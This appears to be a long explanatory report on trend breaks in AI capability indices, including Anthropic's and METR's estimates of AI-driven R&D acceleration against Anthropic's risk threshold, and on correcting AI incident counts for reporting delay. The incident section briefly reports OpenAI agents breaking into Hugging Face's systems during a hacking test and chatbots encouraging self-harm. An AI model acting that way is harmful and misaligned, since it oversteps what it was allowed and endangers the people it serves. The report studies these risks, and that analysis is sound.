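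METR's series could have a similar problem. Its suite combines very short software tasks with longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady improvement will appear to speed up when the frontier moves from the short tasks to the longer ones. Ho and colleagues found that ECI capability predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85), but a shared distortion could also make the two series agree. Breaks in both series are therefore weaker evidence of a speed-up than breaks in two unrelated measurements would be. The flat result on WeirdML doesn't settle the question, because it would follow from either a distortion in the other measures or a real speed-up limited to certain skills.

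The slow growth from March 2023 to February 2024 is unlikely to come from the choice of unit. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year apart, differ by only 0.3 points. A different unit could stretch or shrink the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but only an implausibly abrupt change of scale could turn 0.3 points into a typical year of progress. The slow growth could still come from measurement error, because GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. GPT-4 was also an unusually large advance, so the slow year after it may reflect the timing of big releases more than a lasting pace.

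The proposed distortion in METR's series also seems to come too early. The same critic places the join between short and longer tasks at an average score of about 25%. In Epoch AI's published data, GPT-4 already averaged 36% in March 2023, at least a year before the estimated breaks in both series.

Ho and colleagues tested some of the scale's assumptions. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the benchmark scores about equally well. They also re-estimated the growth rate 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time. The median was 0.54 units a year, close to the original 0.55, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. These checks support the overall trend more than the break, because the paper doesn't report how the slope ratio varied. The similar fit of the two curves also confirms that the data allow more than one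 way to space the models.

A more direct test would compare groups of models that reached the same score at very different times. The groups' trends would bend at the same score if the scale were distorted, but at the same date if progress had sped up generally. Chinese companies are too close to the frontier for this test, since they passed 128 points in September 2024, only four months after OpenAI.

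An analyst can check for a speedup without assuming that every ECI point represents the same amount of progress. Epoch AI converts each ECI value back into an expected score on each benchmark, so the analyst can measure how many months frontier models took to go from 27% to 73% on benchmarks introduced before and after 2024. The comparison would still depend on how wide a range of difficulty each benchmark covers.

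## What happened when Anthropic used a trend break as a risk measure?

Epoch AI looks for changes of slope to describe AI progress. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also uses them to judge risk. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of better ones, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from its models, therefore has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered whether AI was making its research twice as fast.

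### Pace and cause

The AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It adds internal benchmarks, so its points are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic can also use it to score unreleased models. To look for an acceleration, Anthropic takes each of its models that scored higher than all its earlier ones, fits one straight line to the scores before a break date and another to those after it, and divides the second slope by the first. A slope ratio of 2 means that Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

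The slope ratio measures how fast the models improve, but a test of AI's effect on research has to establish why. The pace could double because Anthropic hired more researchers or because its staff found a better training method, with no help from AI. AI could also double the pace of research while the slope ratio stayed at 1, if discoveries were getting harder and progress would otherwise have slowed by half. To tell whether AI has doubled the pace, Anthropic therefore also needs an estimate of how fast it would be progressing without AI.

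### One strong model and a choice of dates

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It reported a slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the break date, in the model's system card, which describes the company's tests of the model.

Figures from the system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, help explain why this range is wide. Anthropic fitted a line to its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which it had released in February. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead at that rate. If a new line must start on the old one and pass through Mythos Preview, its slope depends on how long before Mythos Preview the analyst places the break.

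| Break before Mythos Preview | Points a year after the break | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 48.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 months | 36.8 | 2.7 |
| 6 months | 25.2 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 19.4 | 1.4 |

Every row uses the same Mythos Preview score and the same old trend. Anthropic's fits also included its other models, so their results differ somewhat from these. But one high score and a free choice of break date are enough to produce most of the published range.

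That spring, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 had come less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview only two months after that. He thought this might be the start of an acceleration driven by Anthropic, but that it was too early to tell. His caution was justified, because a single reading above the trend line fits a fluke, a one-time jump and a new slope equally well.

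Opus 4.7 then scored only about 1.0 point above the older line, which Anthropic described as within the error bars of the historical trend. This did not lower the slope ratio, because the calculation includes only frontier records and Mythos Preview already had a higher score. After one unusually strong model, ordinary progress therefore does not affect the ratio for a while. Here that period was about five months, the time the older line needed to reach Mythos Preview's score.

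Opus 4.7 is also weak evidence that nothing had changed, because a model below the frontier doesn't show how strong a model the company could have built at the time. Only later records could settle whether anything had changed.

### METR's access and its estimate

Anthropic's autumn estimates were lower than most of the April range. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, the company reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7 times in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5.

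METR then published an outside estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

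On 5 November METR reported that since October 2025 Anthropic's AECI scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ran from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative ways of doing the analysis. METR's overall judgement, which also drew on interviews and other internal data, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. These wider ranges are better guides than the 95% interval, because an interval from one analysis doesn't normally include uncertainty about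 the choice of analysis.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the estimate was higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, so they come at the end of the series, where each observation has the most influence on the slope.

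A company may keep its strongest model to itself for months, so a series of public releases can miss a recent acceleration. Adding unreleased models corrects this bias, but the analyst has to date all the models in the same way. If the analyst uses release dates for the older models and end-of-training dates for the newest, the newest appear too early. A two-month error would put a model 2.3 points above the old line even if the pace had never changed.

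The supposed date of the break had also moved. In April, Anthropic fitted its old trend to models up to and including Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but METR started the new trend in October 2025. Models released between those dates were therefore part of the old trend in Anthropic's analysis and part of the new trend in METR's.

### A jump, a new slope or a slow baseline?

The simplest alternative to a lasting acceleration is that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump. The table compares a 5.8-point jump in April with a slope that became 1.9 times as steep in October 2025. It shows how far the frontier should be above an assumed old trend of 13.6 points a year in each case.

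| Date | One-off jump in April | New slope from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| July 2026 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| October 2026 | 5.8 | 12.2 |

Mythos Preview fits a one-time step and a new slope almost equally well. The two explanations differ by more than six points in October, so most of the evidence for a new slope comes from the later models, several of them unreleased. The newsletter thezvi likewise says that one could argue from public models alone for a step at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

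The slope ratio also rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added the newest models, but after a one-off jump it should have drifted down. Suppose four record models come out 6, 9, 10½ and 12 months after October 2025, each exactly 5.8 points above the old line. A joined line fitted to the first model alone has a slope ratio of 1.9. Fitted to all four, the ratio is 1.5, because the gap from the old trend stays the same while the time since the supposed break grows.

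This favours a lasting change, but not decisively. A pure jump would give a ratio of 1.5, which is also the lower bound of METR's interval, and two jumps a few months apart would look much like a new slope. Opus 4.6 fits the October date poorly. If the slope had become 1.9 times as steep then, the model would have been about four points above the old trend by February, but Anthropic's April fit counted it as part of that trend. Including it may have tilted the fitted line upwards, in which case the old slope was below 13.6.

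METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, because the other companies' models show less of a change. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that 1.9 is at least partly an artefact of those scores. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would make the lower figure a poorer guide to what happened at Anthropic.

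Anthropic may also have been catching up. A company that starts behind the leaders and overtakes them improves faster than the frontier, even if the frontier keeps its old pace. The public ECI records are consistent with this: they rose at about 15 points a year both before and after GPT-5 in August 2025, and by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record. Anthropic's acceleration would still be real, but it could end once the company was in front.

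A slow baseline would raise the ratio even if growth since October 2025 were not unusual. The new pace is about 26 points a year (1.9 times 13.6). If the old scores understated Anthropic's normal pace and it was really 18.5 points a year, the ratio would be only 1.4. METR lists an unusually low growth rate from 2023 to 2025 as one reason the estimate could be too high, in a summary that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. As with the ECI, more data on new models would not remove this doubt.

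METR also cautions that the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so the index may grow faster than models improve at less clearly defined work. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated (the best models solve nearly everything in them), which makes the newest scores less precise.

The errors could also go the other way. According to the summary on uncutnews.ch, some growth rates had recently risen further, and the AECI had at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR also thinks automating more research tasks could speed up progress again. It found no sign of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

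### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the faster growth began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

We can roughly estimate AI's effect on the pace from these figures. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI's added help. AI's added help therefore multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The table repeats the calculation for METR's other figures.

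| Current pace relative to the old | Pace without AI's added help | Factor due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 2.1 |

With a share of 80%, the factor due to AI reaches 2 only when the overall pace is about 2.7 times the old one. But this leaves out any help AI gave before October 2025. If AI had made research 20% faster in the baseline period and the two effects multiply, a doubled pace would imply a total factor of 1.67 × 1.2 = 2.0. So even with METR's central figures, whether the factor reaches 2 can depend on whether one counts AI's whole contribution or only what it has added since the baseline.

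Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. Staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

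Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the gain from output instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, he argues, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's effective output. He stresses that others at METR disagree. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about quality, since code that takes less effort to produce may be longer and less useful.

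Even a correct figure for researchers' output would not directly give the pace of progress, which also depends on computing power for experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that computing power is fixed and the pace grows with the square root of research output. Doubling every researcher's output would then speed up progress by only 41%, and doubling the pace would require four times the output. METR had expected diminishing returns and dependence on computing power to make a large acceleration unlikely. That makes its conclusion more notable, although most of the evidence that changed its view remains private.

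Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. Bot Mutiny reports that models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life". This finding alone doesn't show that Anthropic is below its threshold, because a dramatic acceleration does not require full automation.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

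In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. Yet it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

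In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

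Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. thezvi quotes her as concluding from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. This is her own conclusion, and it concerns Anthropic's position in the autumn, whereas METR's review covers the models of mid-July.

No trend estimate of this precision can distinguish 1.97 from 2. The burden of proof matters more than that difference. The April range and METR's interval both start below 2 and extend well above it, so neither would require Anthropic to act if it has to do so only once the data show a ratio above 2, but both would if it has to act unless the data show a ratio below 2. A policy that uses a slope ratio therefore needs a rule for uncertain cases as well as a number. An early warning threshold would serve little purpose if the company had to wait for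 proof, since a change of slope takes months to confirm.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded to METR on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to state exactly how much. He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

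Outsiders can't settle the question from what METR published. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its team disagreed about some of it.

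McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was assessing. That argument is stronger for training methods than for the trend. Publishing the AECI scores and dates of the unreleased models would let others refit the two lines without learning how Anthropic built the models, though it would reveal how far ahead the company is. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the Responsible Scaling Policy.

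## What trend do AI incident counts show once reporting is allowed for?

An event enters an AI incident count only if someone, usually a journalist, describes it publicly and an editor or a program then finds the description. A change at either stage changes the count, even if AI systems cause as much harm as before.

### What the two main databases count

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. That is a rise of 55%, or a doubling time of about 19 months. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, the monthly count in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor reached 435 at the start of 2026 and had averaged more than 300 over recent months. By comparison, the AI Incident Database averaged about 30 a month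 in 2025.

The tenfold difference comes largely from the unit of counting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an October 2025 copy of the AI Incident Database, which contained 1,200 incidents and 5,300 press reports about them. The number of reports per incident varies by subject, from 3.8 for deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) to 7.5 for self-driving cars, so a trend in reports can differ from a trend in incidents. The OECD monitor gathers news automatically and also counts hazards, meaning dangers that haven't yet caused harm.

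*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) searched both databases for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left one case for 2024 and three for 2025, so most of the apparent tenfold rise came from repeated coverage.

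The databases also don't share a definition of an AI incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on one. Their own definition includes near misses as well as harmful events, and a database that starts to accept near misses will grow for that reason alone.

### From a count to a rate

A count of incidents is the product of three quantities:

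recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share recorded

Exposure is the opportunity for harm, such as the miles self-driving cars drive or the number of conversations people have with chatbots. Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, which shows whether a technology is becoming more dangerous to use. A count alone can't show this, because it also rises when more people use the technology.

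Mengesha and colleagues estimated the first two quantities for chatbots and self-harm. They put the number of relevant US conversations at 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and the number with a harmful response at 2.4 million and 4 million. Total harm thus rose by a factor of 1.7, while the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12 over the same period. If the estimates are right, the sixfold rise splits into

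6 = 3 (exposure) × 0.56 (harm per conversation) × 3.6 (share recorded)

On these figures, better recording contributed more to the rise than wider use did, and harm per conversation fell. But the growth factor starts from only two incidents, which is a very weak base. The fall in harm per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's published figures on its own models, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every other company's chatbots. They estimate a 59% probability that use grew while harm per conversation did not, 10% that both grew, and 32% that the data support neither conclusion.

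The share of incidents that is recorded is the hardest of the three to measure. Wei and Heim cite a study of US aviation estimating that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reach the official reporting systems. An analyst can use that figure to estimate the total number of collisions from the number reported, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI incidents.

### One event, many agents or victims

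In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents took part. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), an AI Incident Database editor's list of new entries, lists the break-in as one incident, number 1604. It also has one entry for Discord's wrongful ban of more than 8,000 users and one for a scam network with 15,500 web domains. But it has two entries for fake airport videos from Kosovo, one for videos that supported the politician Albin Kurti and one for videos that opposed him.

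Counting victims instead would not produce a better trend. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations lay behind the 12 matching entries for 2025. Two entries account for nearly all of these, so the growth rate would depend on whether the editors happened to include those two. An analyst can avoid this by tracking the number of events and the size of the largest ones separately.

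Splitting events into several entries also adds scatter. Suppose that independent causes, such as scam campaigns, arise at random and that each produces S entries. The variance of the count divided by its mean is then

E[S²] / E[S]

where E denotes the average over causes. If every cause produces one entry, the ratio is 1, as in the Poisson model. If nine causes in ten produce one entry and the tenth produces eleven, the average size is 2, the average squared size is 13, and the ratio is 6.5. Statisticians call a ratio above 1 overdispersion.

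Abraham and colleagues report ratios of 12 to 14 for self-driving cars and deepfakes. These high ratios seem to come from counting press reports, because the ratio for self-driving cars was only 1.2 when they counted each incident once, on the date it happened. For deepfake incidents, the ratio was 1.85 around a fitted trend. The table shows how much the choice matters for the rise from 233 to 362.

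| Variance divided by mean | 95% interval for growth from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1 (Poisson) | 32% to 83% |
| 1.85 | 24% to 94% |
| 13 | −14% to 181% |

Chance alone does not explain the rise under either of the lower ratios, which suit incident counts better. But the intervals are valid only if the editors recorded both years the same way.

### Breaks that come from recording

The AI Incident Database took in fewer reports in 2022. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes this to limited data collection, not to a fall in incidents. A 2025 copy of the database has 98 incidents for 2022 and 149 for 2023, a rise of 52%. If full collection would have found 120 incidents in 2022, the rise to 2023 would be only 24%, and the later growth of more than 50% a year would look like an acceleration that began in 2024.

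The counts for past years also keep growing. Atherton's list gives event dates for all but four of the 148 entries that the database added from May to July 2026. Only 56 took place in those three months, while 35 date from January to April 2026, 41 from 2025 and 12 from 2020 to 2024. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) cites an early count of 346 incidents for 2025. Stanford HAI had 362 by April 2026, and the 41 late entries would bring the total above 400.

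An analyst therefore has to compare counts taken about as long after the end of each year. Stanford HAI's growth rate of 55% is based on two such counts, because its figure of 233 incidents for 2024 is the one the AI Index published a year earlier. Comparing the new 2025 count with an updated count for 2024 would understate growth.

Editors can also create clusters. After reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases, which is why 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026 had 108 new entries, and the numbering leaves at most 109 for February to April. The Kosovo entries make up more than a third of the jump from 109 to 148. Atherton warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurred.

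Shifts in press attention affect incident counts more gradually. Chen and colleagues describe how coverage moved from robots to the social effects of algorithms and then, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, to generative AI, while self-driving cars stayed prominent throughout. Atherton told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Abraham and colleagues tried to measure this effect using Google searches for "deepfake". When search interest was one standard deviation higher, the database had 88% more deepfake incidents, after allowing for a time trend and the spread of deepfake tools, but the size of the effect is very uncertain (p = 0.12).

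Automated classification affects trends by type of harm but not the total. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort every entry in the AI Incident Database. The classification has changed. One version of MIT's page describes a severity scale with 10 categories of harm, and another describes a scale with 13. If a new classifier reclassifies the whole archive, old values change but the series stays consistent, whereas using it only for new entries creates a break in the series on the day of the switch.

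New reporting laws could cause breaks at known dates. The EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Act's duties for high-risk systems had been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. California's law for frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in 2027. The analyst can include a level shift in the logged trend at each of these dates. The shift absorbs the effect of the law, but also any real change that happens at the same time. Comparing harms that the law covers with harms that it doesn't can help separate the two. The laws may have little effect on the present databases because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, none of them requires the authorities to publish the reports.

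Lawsuits can both discourage and prompt incident reports. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies avoid documenting harm because courts could use the documents against them. But lawsuits also bring old cases to light. In Atherton's list, nine of the 11 entries on chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice concern events from before 2026.

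### Correcting for reporting delay

Epidemiologists have the same problem with the latest weeks of an epidemic, when many cases have not yet reached the health authority. They arrange cases by date of event and date of entry in a table called a reporting triangle. Here is an invented triangle for AI incidents as of the end of May. For simplicity, every incident enters the database within three months of the end of the month in which it happened.

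| Month of event | On file at month's end | One month later | Two months later | Three months later | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 12 | 24 | 34 | 40 | 40 |
| February | 13 | 26 | 38 | 44 | 44 |
| March | 14 | 27 | 38 | – | 44 |
| April | 15 | 30 | – | – | 50 |
| May | 16 | – | – | – | 53 |

The latest figures for each month, 40, 44, 38, 30 and 16, appear to show a collapse because the more recent months have had less time to accumulate reports. The earlier rows show how much the counts grow. Between one and two months after the event month, the combined count for January to March rose from 77 to 110, a factor of 10/7. Between two and three months after, the combined count for January and February rose from 72 to 84, a factor of 7/6. Multiplying the two factors gives 5/3, so one month after the event month the database usually has 3/5, or 60%, of the final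 count.

The nowcast divides the count on file by the share F(d) that is usually on file at age d:

estimated final count = count on file / F(d)

For April, this gives 30/0.6 = 50. The corrected series rises throughout.

The estimate of 50 is uncertain because the share on file in a given month differs from 60% by chance. If each incident independently has a 60% chance of being on file, the number still missing has an expected value of 20 and a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.4)/0.6, or about 5.8. The 95% interval for the April total is about 40 to 62. If the analyst knows the 60% only to within ten percentage points, the interval widens to roughly 37 to 65. May has 16 incidents on file at an age when only 30% usually are, so its interval is 34 to 77 even if the 30% is exact.

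The interval must be even wider when estimating a trend, because a trend follows the expected number of incidents per month, and April's actual number would vary around that even with perfect records. The Poisson interval for a count of 30 runs from 20 to 43, and dividing by 0.6 gives 34 to 71 for the expected number. The newest month therefore has little influence on the fitted trend, as in state-space models that weight each observation by its precision.

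### When the delay itself changes

Dividing by 60% is right only if the editors still work at their usual speed. Suppose they have sped up and now file 75% of incidents within a month. The 30 incidents for April then imply a true total of 40, and the nowcast of 50 shows growth that didn't happen. If a backlog has instead reduced the share to 45%, the true total is about 67, and the nowcast misses most of the rise. The analyst can't tell these cases apart until the later columns fill up.

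A research pass distorts the triangle differently, by adding old incidents from many months at once. This makes all the recent growth factors too large, so the next nowcast inflates the counts for the latest months, as if the editors were going to repeat the search.

The result also depends on which delay the analyst measures. The AI Incident Database's page on reporting lag gives the time from the event to the first published report, but the time until an editor creates the entry can be much longer. Abraham and colleagues also measure the delay from incident to report. For deepfake incidents since 2021, they found a median delay of one day, with 97.7% reported within four months. They therefore correct only the latest four months, multiplying the newest month's count by up to five.

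Atherton's list suggests that this correction misses part of the delay. Of the 26 dated entries on scams and impersonation, most of which involve deepfakes, 11 (42%) concern events from before 2026, and all 11 were added at least four months after the event. Based on the delay to the first report, only about 2% should have taken that long. One batch is not a full reporting triangle, and a research pass can raise the share of old cases, but the gap is too wide to rely on a correction based on publication dates. Comparing the weekly snapshots that the database has published since March 2021 would give the actual dates of entry.

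For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal curve to the reporting delays, which allows for a few very long ones. If delays are measured in days, their parameters imply that half of all incidents appear in a report within 17 days but only about 82% within six months. Their correction covers six months, so counts for older months are probably still too low as well. They leave delays that change over time to future research.

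### A comparison with compulsory reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare check on the AI Incident Database because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with the database from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12. Shifting the database by two months, to allow for slow coverage, raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

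Small monthly counts explain part of the mismatch. The database averages about 0.6 such incidents a month, with a variance of 0.75, of which Poisson scatter alone would produce about 0.6. So even if the expected number followed the true rate exactly, the correlation could not be much above 0.4. The two sources also count different things, since few minor collisions make the news.

Neither point explains what happened after the company Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, after one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's reported collisions fell from six to eight a month to almost none, but the average for self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database rose slightly over the next six months because the case attracted so much coverage. The same break-detection method found five breaks in the official series and three in the database, and only two of the dates matched. A break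 in press-based counts can therefore be missing, wrongly dated or in the wrong direction.

From December 2020 to November 2024, the database had 39 incidents for 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat and the rate declined, which Abraham and colleagues take as a sign that growing deployment drives the count. However, the decline has a p-value of 0.27, so the data are also compatible with a constant rate. The rate also includes some incidents outside California, although the mileage covers only that state.

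### Did deepfake incidents break in 2022?

No official count of deepfakes exists, so Abraham and colleagues built a proxy index of exposure from the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools on GitHub. They fitted a negative binomial model to monthly incident counts, using this index, Google searches and a curved time trend as predictors, and then checked the residuals for shifts in level. Raw incidents surged in 2023, but the residuals shifted upwards in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months, a change Abraham and colleagues call irreversible.

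The shift persisted across different rates of down-weighting old tools and different amounts of overdispersion. But the model had already removed a curved trend, so higher residuals mean more incidents than that curve predicts, which doesn't necessarily mean that the incident rate itself jumped in March 2022. The choice of curve partly determines where the residuals are high or low, as with the waves that the Hodrick-Prescott filter creates.

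The number of breaks also depends on the penalty for adding one. With a smaller penalty, the method splits the later period in January 2023 and again in February 2025. The last eight months then average 13.2 incidents a month, the highest rate in the series, but the adjusted level is back near its historical average because the tools had become much more popular. Whether deepfakes were getting more or less harmful per use in 2025 depends on whether popularity on GitHub is a good measure of use, and many scammers use commercial services that don't appear there.

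### A forecast from annual totals

In 2025, a team at an AI forecasting hackathon fitted a Poisson regression to the database's annual totals. The team let the trend in the logarithm of the expected count change slope in 2021, because recorded incidents had begun to rise markedly around then. It also gave recent years more weight and didn't allow the trend to fall. But McGregor had begun work on the database only in late 2018, so editors had to find most earlier incidents afterwards. The change in slope may reflect the start of regular collection.

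To test the model, the team predicted each year from 2022 to 2024 using only earlier years. The forecasts were 91, 120 and 204, all below the recorded totals of 98, 149 and 215, by up to 19%. The average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple rule that scales up the average of the last three years. But the simple rule was closer in 2022 and 2023, and the model's average error was lower only because of 2024, when the rule's forecast was 55 too low.

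The 90% intervals contained all three totals, but only after the team had adjusted their width using those same years. Even without that adjustment, three years would be too few to check a 90% interval.

For 2025 the model predicted 302 incidents, even though it already had part of the year's data, and Stanford HAI later counted 362. For 2030 it predicts 1,902, with a 90% interval of about 1,250 to 2,500. The team describes this range as a six- to elevenfold increase from a base of 215, but from 362 the increase is 3.5- to 7-fold. If growth continued at 55% a year, the 2030 total would be about 3,300, well above the interval. The team also points out that one person compiled about half of the reports in the database. Future counts therefore depend partly on how much time that person has.

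### Shares instead of totals

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the articles in its monitor into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of all coverage rather than the total. The share was rising for some themes, intermittent for others and declining for the rest. If the number of articles doubles because the press pays more attention to AI in general, the shares stay the same. A year of limited intake also leaves them unchanged, as long as it affects all themes equally.

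However, shares don't show whether incidents as a whole are increasing, and a category's share can fall even as its count rises. In the hackathon data, incidents from AI system failures rose from 34 in 2023 to 40 in 2024, while their share fell from 23% to 19%.

MIT's tracker applies the same idea to the AI Incident Database. The share of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share of intentional harm, while the share that MIT attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for about half of all incidents. Booth adds that incidents with malicious actors have grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025.

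Five values in random order have a 1 in 120 chance of rising at every step. The steady rise of fraud is therefore hard to dismiss as noise, although MIT's tool tracks many categories and some would show such a run by luck. MIT says its classifier agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it still describes the patterns as indicative.

Reporting delay also distorts each harm type's share of incidents, because some types are reported later than others. In Atherton's list, 82% of the dated chatbot entries concern events from before 2026, compared with 42% of the dated scam entries. The share of chatbot harms for a year that has just ended is therefore likely to be too low, and will rise as lawsuits and late reports come in.

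### Which trends survive the corrections

Recorded incidents have grown by more than the scatter in the counts can explain. The growth also holds when totals of similar age are compared, and correcting for reporting delay would raise the latest year's count. Recorded malicious use has grown eightfold since 2022, while the total has grown about 3.7-fold. More press attention to AI in general could not produce that difference, but more attention to fraud could, and editors who search for deepfake scams would add to it.

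The counts show no recent change in the pace of growth, but Poisson scatter alone is enough to hide a large one. The totals of 98, 149, 233 and 362 imply growth of 52%, 56% and 55%. If the underlying growth in 2024 was 56%, the counts are compatible with anything from 13% to 114% in 2025. The possible shortfall in 2022 makes the earlier pace more uncertain.

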